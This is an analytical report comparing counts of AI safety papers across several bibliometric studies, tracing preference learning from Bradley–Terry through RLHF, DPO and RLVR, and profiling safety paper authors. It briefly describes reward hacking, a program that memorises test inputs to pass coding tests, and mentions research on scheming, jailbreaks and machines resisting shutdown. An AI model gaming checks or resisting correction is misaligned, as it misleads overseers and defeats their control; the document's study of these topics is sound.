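The tracker and *Whose Safety?* cover largely the same papers. Of the 69,290 papers in *Whose Safety?*, 40,885, or 59%, come from the three conferences in the tracker, and for 2020, 2022 and 2023 the two studies list the same number of papers from those conferences. Both used DeepSeek models and gave them only titles and abstracts. Their four classes are also nearly identical, and both use the phrase "Frontier & Misalignment" in the name of the safety class. All 17 of the tracker's safety topics are among the 19 in *Whose Safety?*. *Whose Safety?* doesn't cite the tracker and describes its topics as adapted from published research agendas,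 so both lists may have a common source.

The agreement is therefore good evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but weak evidence that it measures the right thing, since two similar models given similar definitions tend to make similar mistakes. The Gemma comparison is somewhat more independent because a different company trained that model, but Gemma received the same definitions.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) provide a more independent comparison in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which studies how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, including workshop papers and a large secondary series of language-processing papers that the other two counts leave out. Papers from NeurIPS and ICML 2025 were not yet available. They kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety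 keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to judge whether safety or ethics was the paper's main topic. This left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller's tests show how hard it is to validate such a filter. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41%. In the full run, only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched either list of keywords, so the test papers don't seem to have been typical of the whole set. For the second step, two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions, with a reported Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between them. They agreed on 111 of the 120, which is exactly 92.5%, so this figure appears to be the plain rate of agreement, without the correction for chance that kappa requires.

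### Narrow and broad definitions

*Whose Safety?* matched 4,317 of these papers to its own data and compared the labels. The two studies mostly agree on ethics, but much less on safety. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as ethics, 81% were also ethics in the first stage of *Whose Safety?*. Of the 1,882 papers that they counted as safety, only 27%, or about 510, were safety in *Whose Safety?*. Another 31% were in its class for reliability and explanation, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics.

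The counts differ mainly because the definitions of safety differ. Roytburg and Miller include robustness and all work on explaining AI systems. *Whose Safety?* deliberately uses a narrower definition, taken from the safety frameworks of leading AI companies and the field's own research agendas. It covers aligning, understanding and securing highly capable systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Some of the papers classed as general machine learning use safety words in a different sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where an algorithm avoids actions that its data don't cover well.

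The two counts cover many of the same conferences but largely different sets of papers, even though one uses a narrower definition than the other. The first stage of *Whose Safety?* kept 3,172 safety papers, and only about 680 of them are among the 4,317 matched papers. Part of the gap is due to titles that failed to match and to the missing conferences from 2025, the year with the most safety papers. But a keyword list compiled from surveys of the field also misses papers that a language model would classify as safety research.

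The narrow definition probably also accounts for some of the measured growth in safety research. *Whose Safety?* counts research on attacks that fool an image classifier as reliability, but research on attacks that fool a large language model as safety. Over the past six years many researchers have moved from image classifiers to language models, so someone who studied attacks from 2020 to 2025 may have moved from reliability to safety without any change of motive.

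There is still a good argument for the rule. A chatbot that can write code and act on a user's behalf can do more damage when fooled than an image classifier can, so the same research may really have become more relevant to safety. Anyone who disagrees could add the reliability class to the safety class for every year and see how much of the growth remains. The labels needed for this are planned for release.

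### Why 2% and 8% do not contradict each other

The Emerging Technology Observatory estimates that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. The tracker's latest figure is 8.3%, even though its definition is much narrower. The two figures cover different years and different sets of papers, so they don't contradict each other.

Most of the gap arises because the 2% is an average for 2018 to 2023, while the 8.3% is for 2026 alone. The tracker's average share for 2019 to 2023 is just under 1%, or 215 papers out of 22,661. For 2019 to 2024, newer data from the Emerging Technology Observatory imply a share of a little under 3%, while the tracker's share is 1.9%, lower as expected given its narrower definition.

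| What counts | Papers covered | Years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow definition (tracker) | Three conferences | 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Safety, narrow definition, at least an equal goal | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| Safety, narrow definition, first stage only | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 4.6% |
| Safety or ethics, keywords and then Gemini | Roytburg and Miller's set | 2020–2025, incomplete | 6.3% |
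| Safety or ethics, at least an equal goal | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 9.2% |
| Safety, broad definition, including robustness and bias | English-language AI articles | 2019–2024 | Just under 3% |

The difference in definitions has the opposite effect. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety broadly, including much of what *Whose Safety?* classes as ethics or reliability. Safety and ethics together make up 9.2% of the papers at the ten conferences, without counting any from the reliability class. The observatory would exclude some of those papers, since it leaves out most work on privacy and arguments about what fairness should mean. Even so, under its definition the share at these conferences would probably be several times the 3% it finds in AI research generally.

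The remaining difference is in which papers the total includes. The roughly 2 million AI articles that the Emerging Technology Observatory covers for 2019 to 2024 include many from applied fields such as medicine, where a team training a model to read X-rays has no particular reason to study misalignment. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 31,566 papers in the same years, about 1.6% of that total. Even if all of them had been about safety, they would have added less than two percentage points to safety's share of all AI research.

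## Publication trends in preference learning

Counts of safety papers are a poor measure of the spread of preference learning, because many researchers train systems on people's choices without mentioning safety. Work on preference learning began decades before Russell's argument and moved from robots and video games to language models around 2019. The method became a routine part of chatbot training after 2022. Since early 2025, much of the research attention has gone to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

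### From ranking to chatbots

The statistical model behind most RLHF dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a way of ranking items from pairwise comparisons. Each item has a score, and the probability that a judge prefers item A to item B is

exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)].

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that a judge will choose the first about 73% of the time. Statisticians find the scores that best fit the choices people made. The reward models that Lambert describes usually work the same way, but a neural network calculates each score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

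Machine learning researchers were studying preferences well before chatbots. *‘preference learning’ directory*, a dated reading list by the writer Gwern Branwen, includes papers from 2011 and 2015 on choosing which comparisons to ask people to make. In 2008, a system called TAMER trained a model to predict the scores people gave an agent's actions, then used the predictions to train the agent. Lambert counts TAMER among the first approaches close to modern RLHF.

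The NeurIPS website lists both the 2016 assistance-game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the best-known early RLHF paper, from 2017, under "Ranking and Preference Learning". A count based on this heading would combine two approaches that differ on whether the machine stays uncertain about its goal while it acts, a point central to Russell's proposal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, describes a method in which people compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A network learned from these choices to predict reward, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots, even though people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

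Work on language models followed in 2019 with *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues. They used human judgements to train models to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and online posts. Other teams soon applied the method to summarising whole books and answering questions with a web browser. In 2022, InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained with it to follow instructions in general.

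Outside the largest companies, many developers were slow to follow. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT many people thought example answers alone were enough, and that open research groups could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that preference data cost. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed some of the difficulty by letting developers fit the Bradley–Terry model without a separate reward model (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). In DPO, an answer's score is β × log(*p* / *p*₀), where *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, *p*₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β is a constant. Training the model on comparisons therefore adjusts the scores and the chatbot together, without reinforcement learning.

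No clearly influential model used DPO until autumn 2023, when developers found that it needed smaller training steps than they had been using. Researchers then published variants of it throughout 2024. The timing suggests that this literature grew in large part because DPO was cheaper and more convenient than RLHF. Many groups that could not run RLHF could run DPO, whatever they thought of Russell's argument.

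The technique has also spread to other disciplines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work from conferences on robotics and learning theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) cites new papers in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*, which a count of papers at machine learning conferences would not include.

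The motives authors gave in their abstracts changed between 2016 and 2023. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began with the need for autonomous systems to "pose no unwarranted risks" to humans. A year later, Christiano and colleagues wrote about the practical problem of communicating complex goals. Ziegler and colleagues wanted to make reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues wanted better control of language models and objected that RLHF is "a complex and often unstable procedure".

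The technique seems to have lost its safety motive as it spread, but four abstracts are a tiny sample, and abstracts can leave out what authors care about. For example, the practical tone of the 2017 abstract doesn't show that Christiano and his co-author Dario Amodei were indifferent to safety, since both had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* the year before.

### What citations can show

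The DPO paper and the 2017 RLHF paper are both among the most influential NeurIPS papers of their years. Paper Digest, a website that ranks conference papers by citations in other papers and patents, places the DPO paper (Rafailov et al.) second for 2023 and the RLHF paper (Christiano et al.) fifteenth for 2017. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports that NeurIPS accepted 3,218 papers in 2023 and 679 in 2017, so the DPO paper is in the top 0.1% of its year and the RLHF paper in the top 2.5%.

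Ranks within a year are fairer than raw totals, which favour older papers, but they depend on which other papers came out that year. NeurIPS 2017 also published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Paper Digest's separate "impact factor" reverses the order, with 9 for the 2017 preference learning paper and 8 for DPO, so the ranks are not strong evidence that either paper has had more influence.

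Less direct evidence suggests that the assistance-game paper has a much smaller following, which fits Chan's view that the approach was never widely adopted. No company is known to train its main chatbot with assistance games.

Even exact citation totals would mostly reflect how useful each paper is to people writing other papers. Someone who proposes a new variant of DPO has to cite DPO and compare results with it, and hundreds of people can do this within a year. Researchers have fewer reasons to cite a theory paper that is hard to apply, even if they find it convincing. They also cite the 2017 paper as the standard reference for RLHF, often as background, and a paper on RLVR may cite it only to say what the new method replaces.

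Citations are therefore reasonable evidence that researchers use a technique, but poor evidence of why they use it or what they believe. They would be more informative if someone sorted them by the reason for citing. It would be especially useful to know how many papers that cite DPO also cite any argument about the dangers of fixed objectives.

### Reinforcement learning at five conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban studied topics in 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and CVPR, a computer vision conference. A program took key phrases from each paper's title and any keywords its authors supplied, then merged variants of the same phrase. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, including branches such as multi-agent learning, rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. The label "reinforcement learning" alone accounts for about 595 of the papers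 from 2025.

The number of reinforcement learning papers grew nearly ninefold, but the conferences grew almost as fast, from 2,445 papers to 19,800, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. In 2025 the share was higher at NeurIPS (9.6%) and ICLR (8.8%), which publish more work on general methods.

Khanbayov and Kurban hypothesize that RLHF and related work on language models produced a second wave of reinforcement learning research in 2024 and 2025. Their data give this little support. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in those years, but the five conferences together also grew by 63% between 2023 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban point to the rise of "deep reinforcement learning" and "agent reinforcement learning" at ICML, but both labels also cover work on games and robots unrelated to human feedback.

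The count is also a poor measure of preference learning. A DPO paper need not mention reinforcement learning, because the method is designed to avoid it, but a paper on RLVR, which uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences, would probably be counted. So preference learning could have grown quickly within another topic without affecting these figures. Papers with "language model" as a key phrase rose from fewer than 340 a year up to 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, about 19% of that year's papers. These would include many papers on training chatbots.

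### From RLHF to GRPO and RLVR

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines which techniques researchers mention within each topic. It covers 13,388 papers from May 2023 to April 2026, all from Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a feed of notable new preprints that users select and vote for. A Google language model labelled each paper with two or three topics and four to six technical keywords.

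In mid-2024, about 25% of papers on reinforcement learning had RLHF as a keyword. By early 2025, about 65% had group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was also becoming more common. RLHF and DPO also declined among papers on large language models. Du and colleagues call this "a clear pivot from preference-based to verifiable-reward training".

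GRPO trains a model using scores for its answers. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. For example, if only one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

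GRPO does the same calculation wherever the scores come from. If a reward model trained on human comparisons scored four answers at 6, 4, 4 and 2, GRPO would turn these into +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Lambert includes GRPO in a chapter on techniques "used to optimize reward models (and other signals) throughout RLHF". RLHF and RLVR refer to the source of the reward, and GRPO refers to the algorithm that uses it, so a paper can correctly have both RLHF and GRPO as keywords.

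The 65% figure therefore doesn't show that 65% of these papers used a programmed check. Many probably did, since GRPO became popular along with models that reason through math and coding problems, but the figure for RLVR would be much better evidence. Part of the change may also be in terminology, since researchers were already training models on feedback from running code before the term "RLVR" appeared in autumn 2024.

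The sample has limits too. The feed covers about 2–3% of the preprints on arXiv, the main repository for the field, and its users may be more interested in the latest methods than researchers in general. Each paper gets at most six keywords, so a technical report that covers every stage of a chatbot's training might not get RLHF as a keyword even if the developers used it. The monthly numbers are also small. The 1,268 papers on reinforcement learning average 36 a month over the whole period, with fewer before the topic surged in mid-2025, so 25% in mid-2024 is probably nine papers a month or fewer.

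### Whether RLVR is a return to fixed objectives

RLVR is arguably a return to fixed objectives, in Russell's sense, because its reward comes from a programmed check. Lambert explains that in standard reinforcement learning, the reward is a static part of the environment that the agent's designer can't change. RLHF replaced that reward with a model of human preferences, and RLVR restores a fixed reward wherever a programmed check is available.

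The flaw in the vacuum robot example can return as well. If a coding task comes with five tests, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints stored answers would pass them all and earn the full reward, although it would be useless for any other input.

Developers also use a lot of computing power for this kind of training. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model popularised RLVR, used 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of what it had used to train the underlying model initially. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing power used for leading models.

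Developers have mostly added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to preference learning instead of replacing it. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term RLVR for Tülu 3, an openly documented model that they trained on about a million preference pairs before using RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because the model can answer each RLVR prompt many times, but the preference stage was clearly substantial. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined programmed checks with reward models for general preferences. Companies no longer publish the full training methods for their most complex models, so how they now balance the two is harder to know.

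The continued use of preference data is also weaker evidence for Russell's proposal than it appears. Lambert describes a shift from human to synthetic data, with language models making many of the comparisons. A chatbot trained on another chatbot's judgements is still learning from preferences in the technical sense, but those preferences are less directly linked to what people want.

A topic's share of papers can fall while the number of papers about it rises. For example, if a feed grew from 20 reinforcement learning papers a month, five of them about RLHF, to 100 a month, eight of them about RLHF, the share would fall from 25% to 8% while the number rose by 60%. *Paper Espresso* shows this pattern for large language models as a whole, which made up a falling proportion of its papers while the number of papers about them was still growing. It is unclear whether the same is true of RLHF,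 because Du and colleagues report its percentage but not the number of papers.

The share of papers about a method is a poor measure of how widely it is used. Researchers write about unsolved problems, and Lambert considers RLHF far more established than RLVR. According to *Paper Espresso*, instruction tuning (training a model on example answers) fell to half its peak share of papers within seven months, yet Lambert writes that modern models trained with RLHF always go through it. Preference learning could likewise remain in use while researchers write less about it.

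Seven months is slow compared with the typical topic in the study, which lost half its peak share within one month. The one-month figure probably exaggerates how fast research changes, because many topics have only a few papers a month. Their peak is often an unusually busy month, so a return to the usual number of papers the next month looks like a steep decline.

Whether RLVR counts as a return depends on how far RLHF had moved away. If the only requirement is that the objective come from people's judgements, RLVR is a real step back in mathematics and code, though most chatbots still go through a preference stage as well. If the machine must stay uncertain about the objective, as Russell requires, RLVR is hardly a return, because RLHF doesn't meet that requirement either.

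### Scoring an abstract

An invented example shows how differently the same paper can look under each kind of uptake. Suppose a conference accepts a paper with this abstract:

> Direct preference optimisation gives every human comparison equal weight. We propose Agreement-Weighted DPO, which gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. On a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, our method improves alignment with human preferences and raises the win rate from 61% to 67% without using more resources.

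The win rate is the percentage of head-to-head comparisons in which judges prefer the chatbot's answer to a rival's.

| Kind of uptake | Present? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Yes | The abstract uses "alignment" and "human preferences" |
| Technique | Yes for preference learning, no for assistance games | The chatbot learns from comparisons, but nothing suggests that it weighs different hypotheses about what a user wants |
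| Safety motive | No | The stated aim is a higher win rate |
| Belief in Russell's argument | Unknown | The authors don't mention the argument |

The paper would also be counted differently in each of the existing studies. A search for "AI safety" would miss it. Khanbayov and Kurban's method would probably label it as a paper on language models, not reinforcement learning. *Paper Espresso* would probably give it the keyword DPO, and the two-stage classifier of *Whose Safety?* would probably put it in general machine learning, since the paper has no safety aim.

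Suppose researchers add the sentence "Better alignment is essential for the safe deployment of powerful AI systems" to a preference learning paper. The experiment and results are the same, but the paper now states a safety motive. A strict classifier might treat safety as incidental and exclude the paper, while a looser one would include it. If adding such sentences became fashionable, the number of papers classified as safety papers could rise without any change in what researchers do.

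The example also shows why the win rate is weak evidence that a system has learned what people want. Judges can prefer an answer because it is friendlier or easier to read, and these are real preferences. But Russell is concerned with preferences about what happens in the world, including the consequences of a machine's actions. A judge comparing two texts may not be able to foresee those consequences.

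### How to count preference-learning papers

No one seems to have published a count of RLHF or DPO papers by conference and year. The closest is in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026), which reports covering two papers from 2023, eight from 2024 and 109 from 2025. These figures include only papers selected for a review of a narrower problem, training with little data, and recent work is likely to dominate any review of a young topic. The safety counts use topic labels such as "alignment training", but these cover only papers already classified as safety research.

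Khanbayov and Kurban have released topic labels for every paper in their study, along with its conference and year. Anyone could count preference-learning papers directly by searching those labels for RLHF, DPO and related terms, which would take an afternoon. The count would be a minimum, because authors don't name every technique they use in their titles and keywords.

For a better estimate, researchers would need to read the methods sections, or have a language model read them. They would also need to include older names such as "preference-based reinforcement learning", or the technique would appear to begin when its current name did. For each paper, it would help to record separately:

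- whether preference learning is the subject of the paper, a step in its method or just a point of comparison
- whether the reward comes from people, another AI model, a programmed check or a mixture
- which algorithm uses the reward, such as DPO or GRPO
- whether the authors give safety as a reason for the work

Two people would then label a random sample from each year, including papers that the classifier had rejected, to measure its errors. For a classifier with sensitivity *a* and specificity *b* that reports a share *q*, the corrected share is

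(*q* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

Suppose the classification correctly identifies 90% of preference-learning papers (*a* = 0.90) and correctly excludes 99.5% of other papers (*b* = 0.995). If the reported share rises from 1% to 3%, the corrected share rises from about 0.56% to 2.8%, which is fivefold growth instead of threefold. The error rates could also differ between years, so each year needs its own sample. Papers from before 2019 need particular care because there are few of them and most are about robots and games.

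## What the safety papers study and who writes them

The rapid growth in safety papers could come from researchers who share Russell's concerns about fixed objectives, or from researchers who mainly want to stop chatbots giving dangerous answers. The papers' topics and their authors' affiliations help distinguish the two groups. Interpretability is the largest topic in both 2026 conference counts, while theoretical work on the goals of artificial agents makes up less than 2% of the papers. Most of the recent safety papers come from people with no visible tie to known safety organisations or funders.

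### Topics

In both counts, a language model gave each safety paper a main topic from nearly identical lists.

| Topic | What it covers | Three conferences, 2019–2026 (tracker) | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
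| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its failures | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Making a model resist hostile inputs | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems whose work is hard to check | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for skills such as helping to build weapons | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
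| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | Theory of how agents hold and pursue goals | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | Limiting the damage a misaligned model could do | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| All other topics | | 142 (6%) | 173 (8%) |

The counts differ most on red-teaming and adversarial robustness, but these two topics together make up 25% of the papers in each count. The models probably classified papers differently between the two topics, since a paper that presents a new attack often proposes a defence as well.

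Neither list has a separate heading for learning what people want. Alignment training probably includes most of the RLHF and DPO papers that cite safety as a motive, along with papers on other ways of training a model to behave. In *Whose Safety?*, the phrase "value learning" appears only in the name of a larger group that contains scalable oversight and multi-agent safety. A paper on assistance games could go under alignment training, scalable oversight or agent foundations, so the table can't show how many such papers there are.

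Agent foundations is the closest heading to the theoretical side of Russell's argument, such as why a machine with a fixed objective would resist people switching it off. *Whose Safety?* reports that the topic "almost disappeared", falling from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Those shares correspond to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the amount of theoretical work hardly changed while the rest of safety research grew enormously.

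Most of that growth came from papers on attacking language models, testing them and training them to behave well. These topics made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025. The share on interpretability and monitoring fell from 56% to 33%, although the number of those papers rose from about 19 to more than 400.

The tracker starts with a different topic in the lead. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Each count found only a few dozen safety papers in 2020, so labeling a handful of them differently could reverse the order. *Whose Safety?* also treats attacks on image classifiers as reliability research, a rule that would exclude many early robustness papers.

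Few papers at these conferences directly study the catastrophic risks that dominate public debate about AI safety. *Whose Safety?* found only 28 papers, or 1.3%, on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined. The tracker found 101, or 4.3%, perhaps partly because it includes 2026 and several of these topics are new. Both figures leave out the reports in which AI companies publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. They also count papers by topic rather than motive, so they would miss someone who studies interpretability because they fear that a powerful model could hide its goals.

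### Methods and stated harms

*Whose Safety?* also recorded the methods and evidence that each abstract mentions. A paper can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a system | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
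| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Russell wants machines to learn people's preferences, but only about 24 of the 2,182 safety papers study people directly. This figure understates how much safety research draws on people. A team that trains a chatbot on existing human comparisons uses information from people without running its own study. The count also excludes human evaluation, in which people rate a system's outputs, which has a separate category in the codebook. Even so, few safety researchers at these conferences seem to be studying how people form or express their preferences, which the designer of an assistance game needs to know.

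Only 246 safety papers (11.3%) contain even one sentence about harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. The safety share barely changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. Among the three largest safety topics, it is 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training and 22% for red-teaming. It is highest for auditing and third-party evaluation, at 46%, but that topic has only 13 papers.

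Under the coding rules behind the 11.3%, neither a general phrase such as "harmful content" nor catastrophic risk on its own counts as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract that warned only of human extinction would be among the other 88.7%. The figure shows that safety researchers seldom write about specific harms to particular people, but it doesn't measure how many of them share Russell's worry.

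The harms a paper describes help show why it was written. Of the safety papers, 37% describe no harm of any kind, although the classifier judged safety to be at least an equal goal in all of them. Many of the 37% are probably interpretability papers, because the rules count general insight into how models work as safety research. Another 54% or so describe harm only in safety terms, such as "attacks" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If the 37% also holds for 2025 alone, leaving out the papers that describe no harm would lower safety's share of that year's papers from 6.4% to about 4%.

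Even 4% would be a large change from the field's earlier habits. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from before ChatGPT and recorded how the authors justified their work. According to the detailed results in Abeba Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), performance appeared as a value in 87% of the papers, generalisation in 79% and efficiency in 73%. In contrast, 71% mentioned no societal need, and only 3% rigorously argued for a connection to one. Only one paper discussed possible negative effects, and only one other mentioned that there might be some.

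These 100 papers aren't typical of the field. Highly cited papers tend to offer methods that other researchers can use, and their authors may see less need to discuss consequences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) links funding from large technology companies to more citations, so a highly cited sample probably contains more of those companies' work. Birhane and colleagues found that the 100 papers had increasingly close ties to technology companies and elite universities. A study of ordinary papers would be a better baseline, and *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) offers a way to do one without having to read every paper.

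### Arguments for narrow and broad definitions

*Whose Safety?* uses a narrow definition of safety partly to criticise it. The paper argues that researchers should measure safety work by the definition that has practical effects. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger extra precautions. Most of these frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. The narrow definition also stops ordinary improvements in reliability from counting as progress on safety.

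The authors object that this definition treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as mere bias. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought takes one kind of person to stand for all of humanity. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

Part of this result follows from the definition, which usually puts papers on social bias in the ethics class. The authors acknowledge this and also report a measure that doesn't depend on how papers are classified. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. Some of the others found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm speakers of African American English, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

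This is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers describe harm in different vocabularies. It is weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because an ordinary division of labour between two specialities could produce similar numbers. The finding about alignment training matters for preference learning whatever the explanation, because developers can train a model to match its raters' judgements and still make it worse for people whose speech the raters misjudge.

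The opposite approach counts much more research as safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They searched two large databases for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. After removing duplicates, they had 2,783 candidates, from which they dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

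The remaining papers fall into eight groups according to the kind of risk they address. The largest group covers noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data that make a classifier less accurate. The fourth largest, "lack of control enforcement", includes agents whose goals don't match human preferences. One of its representative papers describes training language models on human feedback. The smallest group covers undesirable behaviour, including arguments about extinction and machines that resist correction.

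From this, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They argue that defining it by existential risk could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe. In Tech Policy Press's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh adds that lawmakers may dismiss safety as science fiction, though she still wants researchers to consider unlikely catastrophes.

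The practical argument is reasonable, but the review isn't enough to establish what the field is. A search for "robust" will return a lot of research on robustness, so noisy data is prominent partly because of the search terms. The review also ends on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in safety papers at the main conferences.

The choice of starting papers probably favoured Russell, if anyone, because he co-wrote three of the 11, including the 2016 paper on assistance games. But only 117 of the candidates came from following citations, so the choice can't have shaped the results much.

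In their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make one observation that suggests some researchers have taken up the safety motive. They report that earlier studies of safer learning agents mostly addressed technical problems in reinforcement learning, while recent ones explicitly aim to align a machine's rewards with human goals, but they don't give numbers for this change. The best-known preference-learning abstracts show the opposite trend, as they focused less on safety once the technique spread to chatbots. Both trends could be real, since different researchers work on safe agents and on chatbots.

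A broad definition is much less useful than a narrow one for measuring how far the field has taken up Russell's argument, though it may well be better for setting policy or attracting researchers.

### Authors from outside the safety community

A growing literature could still be the work of one growing community, so it matters who the authors are.

The tracker's creators searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They looked at affiliations on the first page and at the acknowledgements. A language model then checked each match to separate real ties from passing mentions, which left about 600 papers with a tie.

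In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text was available (16%) did. The number of papers with a tie grew 30-fold, but the number without one grew from four to 804, which accounts for 85% of the total increase.

Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the decline doesn't depend on them. If about 600 papers have a tie overall and 150 of those date from 2026, then about 450 of the roughly 1,330 papers from 2019 to 2025 have one. That is a third, twice the share in 2026. The creators couldn't retrieve another 45 papers from 2026, but even if all 45 had a tie, the share for that year would rise to only 20%.

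The increase in papers with no link to the organisations that have always promoted AI safety is the most direct sign in the publication data that outsiders have taken up the subject. Those organisations could produce a rise in safety vocabulary, or in safety's share of papers, on their own.

The 150 is a lower bound on ties, because the search looked only for names on the list and only in certain parts of each paper. The creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 figure to about 17%. Informal ties are harder to correct for. A professor who became interested in safety through a reading group, or a former fellow of a safety programme who now works at a university, would look like an outsider. New organisations may also be missing from the list, which would exaggerate the decline.

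Other errors run in the opposite direction, because the list includes large AI companies, and an author at Google DeepMind may have no connection to its safety teams. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. These companies lead fewer papers. The organisations that lead the most are MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, with 48, the Montreal institute Mila with 46, and Google DeepMind with 42. The creators warn that their method overstates Mila's count. No organisation leads more than about 2% of the papers.

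Philanthropic funding explains little of the growth directly. The foundation Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next largest philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight papers. Most authors report no such grant, though grants may have led some authors to overstate their concern about safety. Companies' spending on their own safety teams wouldn't show up in these figures.

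In the wider scientific literature, safety research also comes from large general institutions. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which defines safety research broadly, lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of safety articles, with Tsinghua University fifth.

Some of these outsiders may be convinced by arguments about powerful machines, and others may simply have moved from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots. The tracker's data could help distinguish the two groups, because they include each paper's topic and ties. If authors without ties mostly write about jailbreaks, while those with ties write about scheming and oversight, then more researchers have taken up the subject than have accepted Russell's reasons for caring about it.

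### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

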